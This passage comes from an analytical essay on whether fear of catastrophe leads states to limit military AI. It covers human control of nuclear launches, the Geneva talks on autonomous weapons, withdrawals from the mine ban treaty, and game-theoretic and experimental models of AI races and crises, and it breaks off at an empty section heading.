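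Parties to the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference shortly afterwards. On 4 December the 75 parties warned about AI in command, control, communication and early warning, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced them anyway. Her evidence was that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France had extended compensation to people harmed by its own. If she is right, nuclear powers responded to identifiable victims of past explosions but not to a warning about a future war, which fits the rival claim that victims move governments more than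 severity does.

### A real norm or a free promise?

The table sets out how far each promise or demand reaches.

| Date | Who made it | What people must control | Does it reach warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Yes, but human involvement is enough |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
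| December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | The whole command, control and communications system | Yes |
| October 2026 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| November 2026 | United States and China, according to Bessent | "Any military decisions" or "major military actions" | Unclear |
| December 2026 | 75 parties to the ban treaty | Nuclear weapons, with a warning about AI in command and early warning | Yes |

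Nuclear-armed states readily promise to keep the launch decision in human hands. They promise little that would restrict their use of AI for warning and advice, and they did not support the resolution that called for more. American, Chinese and Russian sources see uses for AI in both of these areas.

One explanation is that the promises require no change of plan, because a leader who handed the launch decision to a machine would give up the greatest power of the office and might die because of a software fault. India fits this explanation well. The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, and describes the country's military AI industry as still at an early stage.

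But a promise can be easy to make because governments already fear the harm. If leaders keep the launch decision for themselves because a mistake would be so terrible, then severity does influence what governments do. That doesn't show that they will accept limits they dislike, which must be true for the argument from severity to hold.

There are also reasons to think the promises have created a norm, meaning a rule that governments feel some pressure to follow. Perimeter shows that automatic retaliation has tempted at least one government, so ruling it out may remove an option that some military would like to keep. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, is not among the four states whose promises the resolution's preamble mentions. The promise by the United States and China also seems to have survived a change of American president, even though the new president opposes almost any international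 regulation of AI. Once a government has said publicly that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, officers and legislators can object if it starts to plan otherwise.

The votes against resolution 80/23 are not conclusive either. Russia objected to the forum, and other governments may have disliked the resolution's claim that only the elimination of nuclear weapons offers an absolute guarantee against their use. Some may believe that better warning software would prevent a war, in which case fear of catastrophe would be a reason to want more AI in the warning system. Governments can therefore agree about how bad a nuclear war would be and still disagree about which rule to adopt.

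Further promises of the same kind would be weak evidence that a government follows a real norm. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to follow such a norm or to have none and lose nothing by promising. The observer expects the government to promise human control 95 percent of the time in the first case and 90 percent in the second. Hearing the promise should then raise the observer's probability of a real norm from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

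Now suppose the government cancels a warning program because officers could not check its output. The observer might expect this half the time from a government that follows the norm, but only 5 percent of the time from one that doesn't. Starting again from 50 percent, the probability of a real norm would rise to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 91 percent

Definitions would be the easiest evidence of this kind to produce. A government could publish a list of the actions it considers critical and state how many minutes a person must have to review a warning. It could also require that officers see data from at least one sensor without AI processing. Each of these might rule out equipment that the military wants, so a government that only wanted to look responsible would have reason to avoid them. For the Shenzhen understanding, a written list of "major" actions would be a good start.

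Verification would be stronger evidence but is much harder to arrange. Inspectors can count missiles, and the United States and Russia limited their arsenals by treaty until the last such agreement expired in early 2026. Satellites cannot photograph software, and a military could change it as soon as inspectors left. Letting a rival examine a nuclear command system might also show the rival how to attack it, so a government that refuses inspections may still be keeping its promise.

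Less intrusive measures could provide some evidence. Governments could describe how they test AI before using it in a command system, or hold exercises in which officers have to recognise and reject a false warning from a program. Resolution 80/23 invited nuclear-weapon states to report voluntarily on such measures. These reports could be misleading, but over several years they would at least let outsiders notice contradictions.

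Purchases would be the best evidence of a government's priorities, because they involve money and military capability. A government that took human control seriously might pay for a separate warning channel without AI, or choose a slower system that officers could understand. The American commander's remark that AI is now integral to Strategic Command's mission suggests that spending is moving towards more AI, though he was not describing launch decisions. This evidence is difficult to use because a defence ministry can buy or cancel a program in secret.

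## Autonomous weapons: severe but not nuclear

Governments may promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches because they fear the harm, or because they have no use for the automation. Autonomous weapons help show which reason matters more, because many armies want them and a mistaken attack, though deadly, would usually kill far fewer people than a nuclear war. If severity matters most, governments will probably accept limits on these weapons that are somewhat weaker than those on nuclear command, but the governments that build them will probably accept hardly any if usefulness matters most.

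Autonomy is useful partly because a drone that finds its own target can still attack when an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot. One soldier can also send many such drones at once. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that drones caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Many of those drones have human pilots, so his remark is only indirect evidence of the value of autonomy, but an army that depends this heavily on drones has reason to want them to work without a pilot.

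### The Geneva conference

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its rules are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon. The latest, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that they proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by that year's annual meeting. They did not specify prohibitions. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

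The United States preferred guidelines to a treaty, arguing that international humanitarian law, which governs how armies may fight, already covers these weapons. Russia, India and Turkey took the same view (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). In October the United States offered a five-year process leading to a non-binding text (Excélsior, *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*). Some governments also argue that autonomous weapons could harm fewer civilians than soldiers do.

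The American argument is partly right, because existing law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. But it doesn't specify how much a commander must know about what a machine will attack, or how long the machine may search without supervision. If opponents thought existing law was strict enough, they should have had little reason to oppose a protocol that only restated it. They may have feared that other states would later interpret the text more broadly, or that definitions written now would fit future weapons poorly. Either way, they expected a treaty to restrict them more than present law does.

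Russia also obstructed the conference for a reason unrelated to autonomous weapons. The European Union, an observer at these meetings, had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and avoid politics. The United States was among the countries that objected. Because of this dispute, two smaller meetings the week before the conference ended without an agenda. The review conference, which ran from 16 to 21 November 2026, never formally adopted one either, so delegates worked informally all week.

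They spent the last night weakening the text to win over Russia and the United States. Magnus Løvold lists the successive drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

1. On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would set out existing law and develop further rules where appropriate.
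2. The framework protocol became an ordinary protocol.
3. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which would be a protocol unless states decided otherwise.
4. The presumption that it would be a protocol disappeared.
5. At about 2 a.m. the draft asked states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

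The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of experts now has two years to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said this keeps a binding treaty possible. But the group also works by consensus, so Russia or the United States can refuse again in 2028.

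The previous review conference, in December 2021, ended in much the same way. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The conference told experts to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days in 2022. In five years the experts' task has advanced from possible measures to an instrument. The American refusal also predates Donald Trump's second term. In 2021 Joe Biden's delegation offered a voluntary code of conduct instead of a treaty, so the refusal is hard to attribute to one president's dislike of international rules.

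### Votes and pledges outside Geneva

On 29 October, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling on parties to the convention to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus as opponents. Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

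In December 2025 the full Assembly had adopted a milder text by 164 votes to 6. It asked states to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations summary. The sponsors therefore lost almost no votes by asking for negotiations outright. This could mean that support is firm, or that many delegations did not regard the vote as a commitment. The passage calling for negotiations did not require the instrument to be binding, so a government that wanted only guidelines could support it.

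Fewer countries support binding rules, but the number is still large. About 100 backed them in Geneva, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, and Løvold counts 130 that have at some point signalled support for a treaty. Some important arms producers probably account for part of the difference. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that opposed a new binding law. None of the six had voted against the December 2025 resolution, and only Turkey had abstained.

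China's position is less clear. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, favouring a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the states that wanted new law on autonomous weapons, but China wanted to ban only their use. Such a ban would let China keep developing and stockpiling them, so it would give up much less than under a full ban.

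The United States was also one of only five states to oppose the December 2025 resolution on military AI in general, which 167 supported. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that American diplomats said deciding the future of AI at the UN would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty". The talks the resolution called for would not have taken any weapon from the American military, so the usefulness of the weapons doesn't explain this vote well. Hostility to international rules explains it better, though it can't account for the longer-running American resistance to a treaty.

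A separate series of summits on responsible military AI aims only at voluntary principles. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the documents from the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. China endorsed the first but not the second. Reuters reported that at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. The United States and China did not sign, but Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine did. Ukraine is at war and the other four build advanced weapons for export, so governments can be willing to make promises about a technology they find useful, at least when the promises have no legal force.

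### Why states give up some weapons

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared past attempts to restrict weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They argued that states want a limit when a weapon's perceived horribleness outweighs its military value. Whether the limit works depends partly on how clear it is, whether states can verify that others comply, and how many states have to cooperate.

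A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel wounds or harms civilians indiscriminately, even if it kills few people. Horribleness is therefore closer to the dread that psychologists measure than to severity, meaning the number of possible deaths.

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), the law professor Sean Watts looked for traits that make weapons easier or harder to regulate. Effective and widely deployed weapons are harder to regulate, as are weapons whose wounds army doctors already know how to treat. Weapons are easier to regulate if they have a bad reputation or could upset the balance of power, since the states that benefit from that balance want to preserve it. Novelty has both helped and hindered regulation. Governments agreed in 1899 to a temporary ban on dropping bombs from balloons, but they resisted limits on submarines,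 which were also new.

The table below applies the factors to four weapons. The entries are rough judgements. For the three banned weapons, they describe the period when states were negotiating each ban.

| Factor | Blinding lasers | Chemical weapons | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived horribleness | High, because the blindness is permanent | Very high | High, because mines maim civilians long after a war | Disputed: a machine chooses whom to kill, but with ordinary explosives |
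| Military value, or effectiveness | Low | Low against troops with masks | Moderate, and higher on a threatened border | High and rising |
| Clarity of a limit | Fairly clear, though lasers that only dazzle are legal | Clear: no use at all | Clear: no use at all | Unclear, since autonomy has degrees |
| Verification | Hard, but few states had a reason to cheat | Inspectors visit factories and stockpiles | Partial, since people find mines in the ground | Very hard, since software can change overnight |
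| States that must cooperate | The few able to build them | All major powers | Many, but a partial ban still clears land | All leading producers |
| Novelty | New | Decades old | Old | New |
| Deployment | Almost none | Large stockpiles | Tens of millions in the ground | Limited but growing |
| Wounds doctors can treat | No | Only with special equipment | Partly, often by amputation | Yes, as after any explosion |
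| Disruption of the balance of power | Small | Moderate | Small | Potentially large |
| Notoriety | Moderate | Very high | Very high | High |
| Result | Ban in 1995 | Ban on use in 1925 and on possession in 1993 | Ban in 1997, without the largest powers | No specific rules |

The United States, Russia and China joined the bans on blinding lasers and chemical weapons but never joined the ban on mines. Military value explains this better than horror does, since all three weapons seem horrible. No army relied on blinding lasers, and gas did little against troops who had masks and could retaliate with gas. Mines can slow an invasion cheaply, and all three governments wanted to keep them.

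The ban on blinding lasers is the hardest case to explain if severity makes governments willing to regulate. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy dead but may not use a laser designed to blind him for life. Most people would consider death the more severe harm, but states banned these lasers because they could give them up without losing a war. Nuclear weapons threaten far more people than gas or mines, yet every state that has them has refused to join the treaty banning them.

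Explaining bans by a weapon's low military value can become circular, because historians may call a weapon useless on the grounds that states abandoned it. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that low usefulness does not fully account for the aversion to gas, since armies have found uses for it and moral stigma affected what they considered doing. Iraq's use of gas against Iran in the 1980s supports his first point, because the attacks worked against troops who often lacked protection. A fair test of the military-value explanation would need a weapon whose usefulness changed after it was banned but which remained just as horrible.

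### The mine ban under threat

Mines are the weapons most like a recurring error, because they kill and injure people one or two at a time, often years after a war ends. Campaigners could introduce diplomats to survivors and show them where people had been hurt. When negotiations within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only partial restrictions in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write a full ban outside the convention. They finished the treaty in 1997, and more than 160 states eventually joined it.

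Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made mines more valuable to Russia's neighbours, though mines were still just as harmful to civilians. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. According to Bjertén and Varella, the reasons these countries gave at the UN included defence needs and the changing security environment. Poland said that a NATO member had to preserve a "credible defense posture", while Finland promised not to lay mines in peacetime.

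Of the six NATO members that have a land border with Russia, five left the mine ban treaty and only Norway stayed. The harm to civilians was the same for all the treaty's members, so the pattern of departures fits the mines' military value much better than the severity of their harm. The governments that left may also have considered invasion the more severe harm, in which case severity gave them a reason to abandon the ban.

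Ukraine, also a member, announced that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state that is at war when its withdrawal notice runs out can't leave until the war ends. Bjertén and Varella call the suspension a dangerous precedent because it suggests that governments can pause humanitarian duties in wartime, when people most need the protection.

The departures do not prove that such agreements fail under threat. More than 150 other states remained members, though few of them expect an invasion. The five that left had kept their obligations for years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and they gave public notice instead of laying mines secretly. In December 2025 the General Assembly still voted 159 to 1 to support the treaty, with the five among 19 abstentions. The ban therefore restrained governments until they faced a serious threat of war, which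 is when a limit on weapons matters most.

Of the five, only Poland also abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution that month, and none voted against it. The others could still want such weapons for the same border, but voting for talks doesn't stop them from buying any. The mine ban, by contrast, had required them to do without a weapon they thought they needed.

### Does the consensus rule hide a willing majority?

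Campaigners argue that most governments care enough about the harm to want a treaty, but that a few military powers use the consensus rule to block one. Løvold reports that Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, blamed that rule for an "empty agreement". The public also seems to agree with the campaigners. In a survey for the institute, 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The institute campaigns for a treaty, and a general question about controlling weapons is easy to agree with, but earlier polling by Ipsos in 28 countries also found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons.

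A simple calculation shows how powerful the rule is. Suppose each of the 128 parties is 99 percent likely to accept a text, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is

0.99^128 ≈ 28 percent

If each state is 95 percent likely to agree, the chance of consensus falls to about one in 700. Real governments influence one another and trade favours, so the true odds differ. But a failure to reach consensus among so many states is very weak evidence of what most of them want.

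But the same rule allowed the ban on blinding lasers in 1995, and the Conference on Disarmament, which also works by consensus, completed the text of the chemical weapons ban in 1992. Any state could have vetoed these bans, but the major powers did not value the weapons enough to do so. They do value autonomous weapons enough to block a ban. The Geneva talks therefore understate the support for a treaty, as campaigners argue, but the sceptics are right that military usefulness explains which states withheld consent.

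If the 130 countries that support a treaty on autonomous weapons signed one tomorrow, its rules would not apply to weapons built by the United States, Russia or Israel, which have withheld their support. The treaty might still have some influence, since the mine ban almost ended the legal trade in mines, even among states that never joined. But the stigma would probably be weaker for autonomous weapons than for mines, because an observer who sees a wrecked drone can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose its target.

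The voting record also offers some evidence against a purely military explanation. Antena 3 reports that Ukraine was among the European and NATO states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, though few countries have a stronger military reason to want autonomous drones. But Ukraine is under attack, so it also has reason to fear other countries' drones, and it may have expected Russia to block the text anyway. Its stated position would be stronger evidence of willingness to regulate if it accepted a limit on a weapon it was already using.

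The weapons' usefulness could also lead the major powers to change their minds. Autonomous drones are relatively cheap to make, as campaigners told Excélsior, and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has warned that they could soon become widely accessible. If armed groups or much weaker states began using them to destroy expensive tanks and ships, the major powers might decide that they had more to lose from the weapons than to gain, even if the harm to civilians had not changed. By Watts's reasoning, a disruptive weapon becomes easier to regulate at that point.

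Clearer limits might also make it easier for states to agree. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and those that directly target people. A state could accept the ban on targeting people and keep a drone that attacks only tanks. But most tanks have people inside, and the drone might confuse a tank with a bus, so negotiators would still have to decide which objects a machine may attack and where. The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to define, because an army would have to say how much testing makes a weapon predictable.

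Supporters of a treaty could write one without Russia's consent. They could negotiate among willing states, as governments did for the mine ban and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Campaign groups have also suggested using the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the choice depends on whether the talks of 2027 and 2028 achieve anything and, if they don't, whether the majority has the political will to move elsewhere. States that moved would have to accept binding limits while their rivals remained free of them. Human Rights Watch urged governments to move the negotiations in 2021, but five years later governments were still trying to persuade Russia and the United States in Geneva.

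## Does the fear of catastrophe survive rivalry and crisis?

A government that limits its autonomous weapons while its rival keeps building them is less likely to cause an accident but more likely to lose a war. Premise 3 of the argument from severity is that governments fear a catastrophe enough to accept limits despite such a rivalry, and to keep accepting them in a crisis. A June 2023 editorial in Nature argued nearly the opposite, that such fear intensifies the race. Either view can be true, depending on what a government thinks it would lose by falling behind.

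### A race between two states

Imagine two states that each decide whether to race towards a more powerful AI system or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains g and the other loses l. Racing can also cause a catastrophe that costs each of them C, with probability q1 if one state races and q2 if both do. The average scores of the state choosing a row are:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
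|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −l − q1 × C |
| Race | g − q1 × C | −q2 × C |

There are good reasons to think a race to build AI would make catastrophe more likely. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would leave less time and fewer resources for research on keeping AI under control, and would encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

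If the other state holds back, it is better to hold back too when 0 is more than g − q1 × C, which means

q1 × C > g

If the other state races, it is better to hold back when −l − q1 × C is more than −q2 × C, which means

(q2 − q1) × C > l

So if its rival holds back, a state compares the gain from a lead with the danger of racing alone. If its rival races, it compares the loss from falling behind with the danger it would add by joining in. The table uses the invented values q1 = 0.02, q2 = 0.05, g = 10 and l = 40.

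| C | Lone racer | State left behind | Each state if both race | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | −42 | −5 | Race | Race |
| 1,000 | −10 | −60 | −50 | Hold back | Race |
| 2,000 | −30 | −80 | −100 | Hold back | Hold back |

At C = 100 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, but when both race, each gets −5 instead of the 0 it would get if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says supporters of an AI race see the situation this way. It disputes their view, arguing that racing raises several risks and makes opponents more likely to race.

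At C = 1,000 the two states are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. This is the case for any C between 500 and 1,333. At C = 2,000 each would hold back even if the other raced. The probabilities are the same in every row, so greater severity alone makes both states switch from racing to holding back, as premise 3 requires.

### If falling behind means ruin

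This result depends on l staying at 40 while C grows. But a government that believes a superintelligence could destroy humanity may also believe that a rival who controlled one could destroy or rule its country. Suppose falling behind brings a 5 percent chance of a ruin as bad as the catastrophe, so that l = 0.05 × C. To hold back against a racing rival, a state would then need

0.03 × C > 0.05 × C

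which is false however large C is. Severity is on both sides and cancels out. A state in this position should hold back only if joining the race would add more danger than losing it would, and that depends on probabilities alone.

The reply to restraint doesn't change, because the first condition does not contain l. The states therefore remain in an assurance game at any C above 500, and each has to guess what the other will do. If p is the chance it gives to the other state holding back, it should hold back when

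p × (q1 × C − g) > (1 − p) × (l − (q2 − q1) × C)

| C | Trust needed if l = 40 | Trust needed if l = 0.05 × C |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 92 percent | 86 percent |
| 1,000 | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| 2,000 | None | 57 percent |
| 10,000 | None | 51 percent |

In both columns, a more severe catastrophe lowers the trust a government needs in its rival before it holds back. But when falling behind means ruin, the required trust never drops below 50 percent, however severe the catastrophe, so a government that thinks its rival will probably race should race too.

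A single doubter can also start the race. Suppose C is 1,000 and one government thinks the chances of catastrophe are a tenth as high, 0.002 and 0.005. That government will race whatever the other does, even though it may agree completely about how bad the catastrophe would be. The government that takes the danger seriously will then race too. A doubter is more likely to be present when there are more than two racers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

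### Groups that face a shared disaster

Economists and biologists have tested a version of this game in which nobody gains by getting ahead of the others. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, its members kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group. Five of the ten groups that faced a 90 percent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent.

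A student who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20 if everyone else did the same. In a group that paid nothing, each student could expect to keep €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. The groups therefore acted roughly in their own interests, though half of them still failed when the disaster was almost certain. The experiment varied the likelihood of the loss, not its size, so it supports the view that governments need to believe in a catastrophe before its severity can influence them.

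Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, separated uncertainty about the size of a disaster from uncertainty about what would trigger it. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip the group contributed paid each member €0.05. In the simplest version, each member lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Before buying, the students exchanged nonbinding proposals and pledges.

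| What the students did not know | Average contribution | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing was hidden | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| The loss (anywhere from €10 to €20) | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| The chips required (anywhere from 100 to 200) | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

When students knew their group needed 150 chips to avert disaster, a fair share of 15 cost each student €6 and saved them €15, provided the others also bought theirs. When the requirement could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowered the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That was worth 15 cents to each of the ten members, or 20 cents with the usual payment. Once the cheap chips had gone, the next one cost its buyer €1 and brought the whole group €2, so everyone wanted somebody else to buy it. Students in these groups pledged about 16 chips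 each and contributed about eight.

Greater severity could in principle have made up for the uncertainty. By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip would have been worth its price to the buyer if the loss had been more than €95, over six times the actual €15. With a €15 loss, the chip would have been worth buying only if the range had been narrower than about 16 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether such a dividing line exists and found strong evidence that it does, with behaviour changing sharply around it.

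Governments negotiating over AI are in the same position as the students who didn't know how many chips they needed, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people could lose control of it. American legislators have written a threshold of 10^26 operations into law, but nothing suggests the danger begins there. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, though perhaps not enough to stay safe.

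Premise 3 is more likely to hold in these experiments than in international politics, because students who contributed too much lost only a few euros to strangers, while a state that holds back too much might lose its independence.

### Adding a rival

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people competed online in pairs, playing companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player in front at the end won 100 points. But a winner could lose everything in a setback, and the more often they had chosen unsafe development, as a share of rounds, the more likely a setback was. The maximum chance of a setback was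 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the risk could reach 90 percent than when it could reach 60 percent, but found no significant difference among the 338 people they analysed. The rival's last move mattered more. When the two players were level and one had just chosen the safe option, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose the unsafe option next. Players who were behind also took more risks than those in front.

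Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is a poor guide to a catastrophe that both sides would share. Still, it suggests that people in a race pay more attention to each other than to changes in the danger.

#### How enmity affects caution

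*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams give up safety for speed. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. It succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for another team's success, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

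If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each settles on a safety level of µ/(e × n), or on full safety if that number is above 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | They know no capabilities | They know only their own | They know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
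| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80 percent | 83 percent | 83 percent |

In this model, severity matters through enmity, which measures how bad losing to a rival is relative to disaster. Suppose disaster becomes twice as bad compared with success, while losing to a rival is no worse than before. Enmity then falls from 1 to 0.5, and for two teams who know everyone's capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 67 to 42 percent. But if a rival's victory also comes to seem twice as bad, enmity returns to 1 and the risk to 67 percent. The two effects cancel, as they do in the game between two states.

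This race is more dangerous when teams know how close their rivals are, because the leading team sets its safety level in proportion to its lead. It can be careful if it knows it is far ahead, but it cuts corners if it knows a rival is close behind.

#### When racers can watch and respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied two firms that can react to each other. Both develop a technology that may cause a disaster, and each can stop for good at any time. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, a firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out slowly, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain. Disaster is also certain if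 they trust each other's rationality too little. Better monitoring can make things worse for a while, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

*Racing to Ruin* quotes two laboratory heads who described such preferences in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that it was "very hard" to have an enforceable agreement.

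Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) contains the theoretical result most favourable to premise 3. In its model, firms can slow down, pause and restart, and the danger depends on how far the leading system is ahead of safety research. The paper compares two outcomes, racing and careful pacing. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable when it is at a middle level, and only pacing is stable when it is high. These three stages closely match those at C = 100, 1,000 and 2,000 in the game between states.

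Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but in their model a disaster ends both firms' profits, while falling behind only reduces them. The model therefore leaves out the case governments worry about most, in which falling behind means ruin. It also assumes that both firms know how dangerous the technology is.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a better reason for optimism about rivals seeing each other's progress than *Racing to the Precipice* gives for pessimism. Its model lets rivals respond to each other instead of choosing once, which is more realistic because states compete for years and can respond to what they see. But pacing is harder to sustain when the firms in the model can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before the other finds out. Laboratories do use AI models they have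 not released, as OpenAI's test of an unreleased model in July 2026 showed.

### How a crisis changes the incentives

In a crisis, each side can use the other's fear of catastrophe to make it back down. Suppose the two states again face C = 2,000, with l = 40, but a lone racer now gains 50 instead of 10, perhaps because a territory is at stake. A state that pushes ahead while the other backs down scores 10. The one that backs down scores −80, but it would score −100 if it pushed too. Each therefore wants to convince the other that it will not back down. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this tactic as brinkmanship, in which a government deliberately raises a risk that both sides share, and which works only because the other side fears the catastrophe.

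Fear can also encourage smaller fights. Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that when neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel safer using force below that level. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a year later Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir, starting a war that killed more than a thousand people. The same fear limited that war, since India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line.

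The net effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how dangerous each clash is and how often clashes happen. Suppose two rivals have one border clash every ten years, with a 2 percent chance that it becomes a nuclear war. If fear of such a war makes them more careful in each clash, that chance might fall to 1 percent. But if they also feel safe enough to have four clashes in ten years, the risk over the decade rises from 2 percent to nearly 4 percent. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches might have a similar effect if it made governments feel freer to use autonomous drones and cyberattacks against each other.

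A crisis leaves little time to find out what the other side is doing. In Barrett and colleagues' model of mistaken launches, weapons that halved the 20 minutes leaders have to decide would raise the share of false alarms still unresolved when time ran out from 0.3 percent to about 6 percent. Fear alone might then tempt each side to automate more of its response, which would leave the other with even less time.

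#### Language models in simulated conflicts

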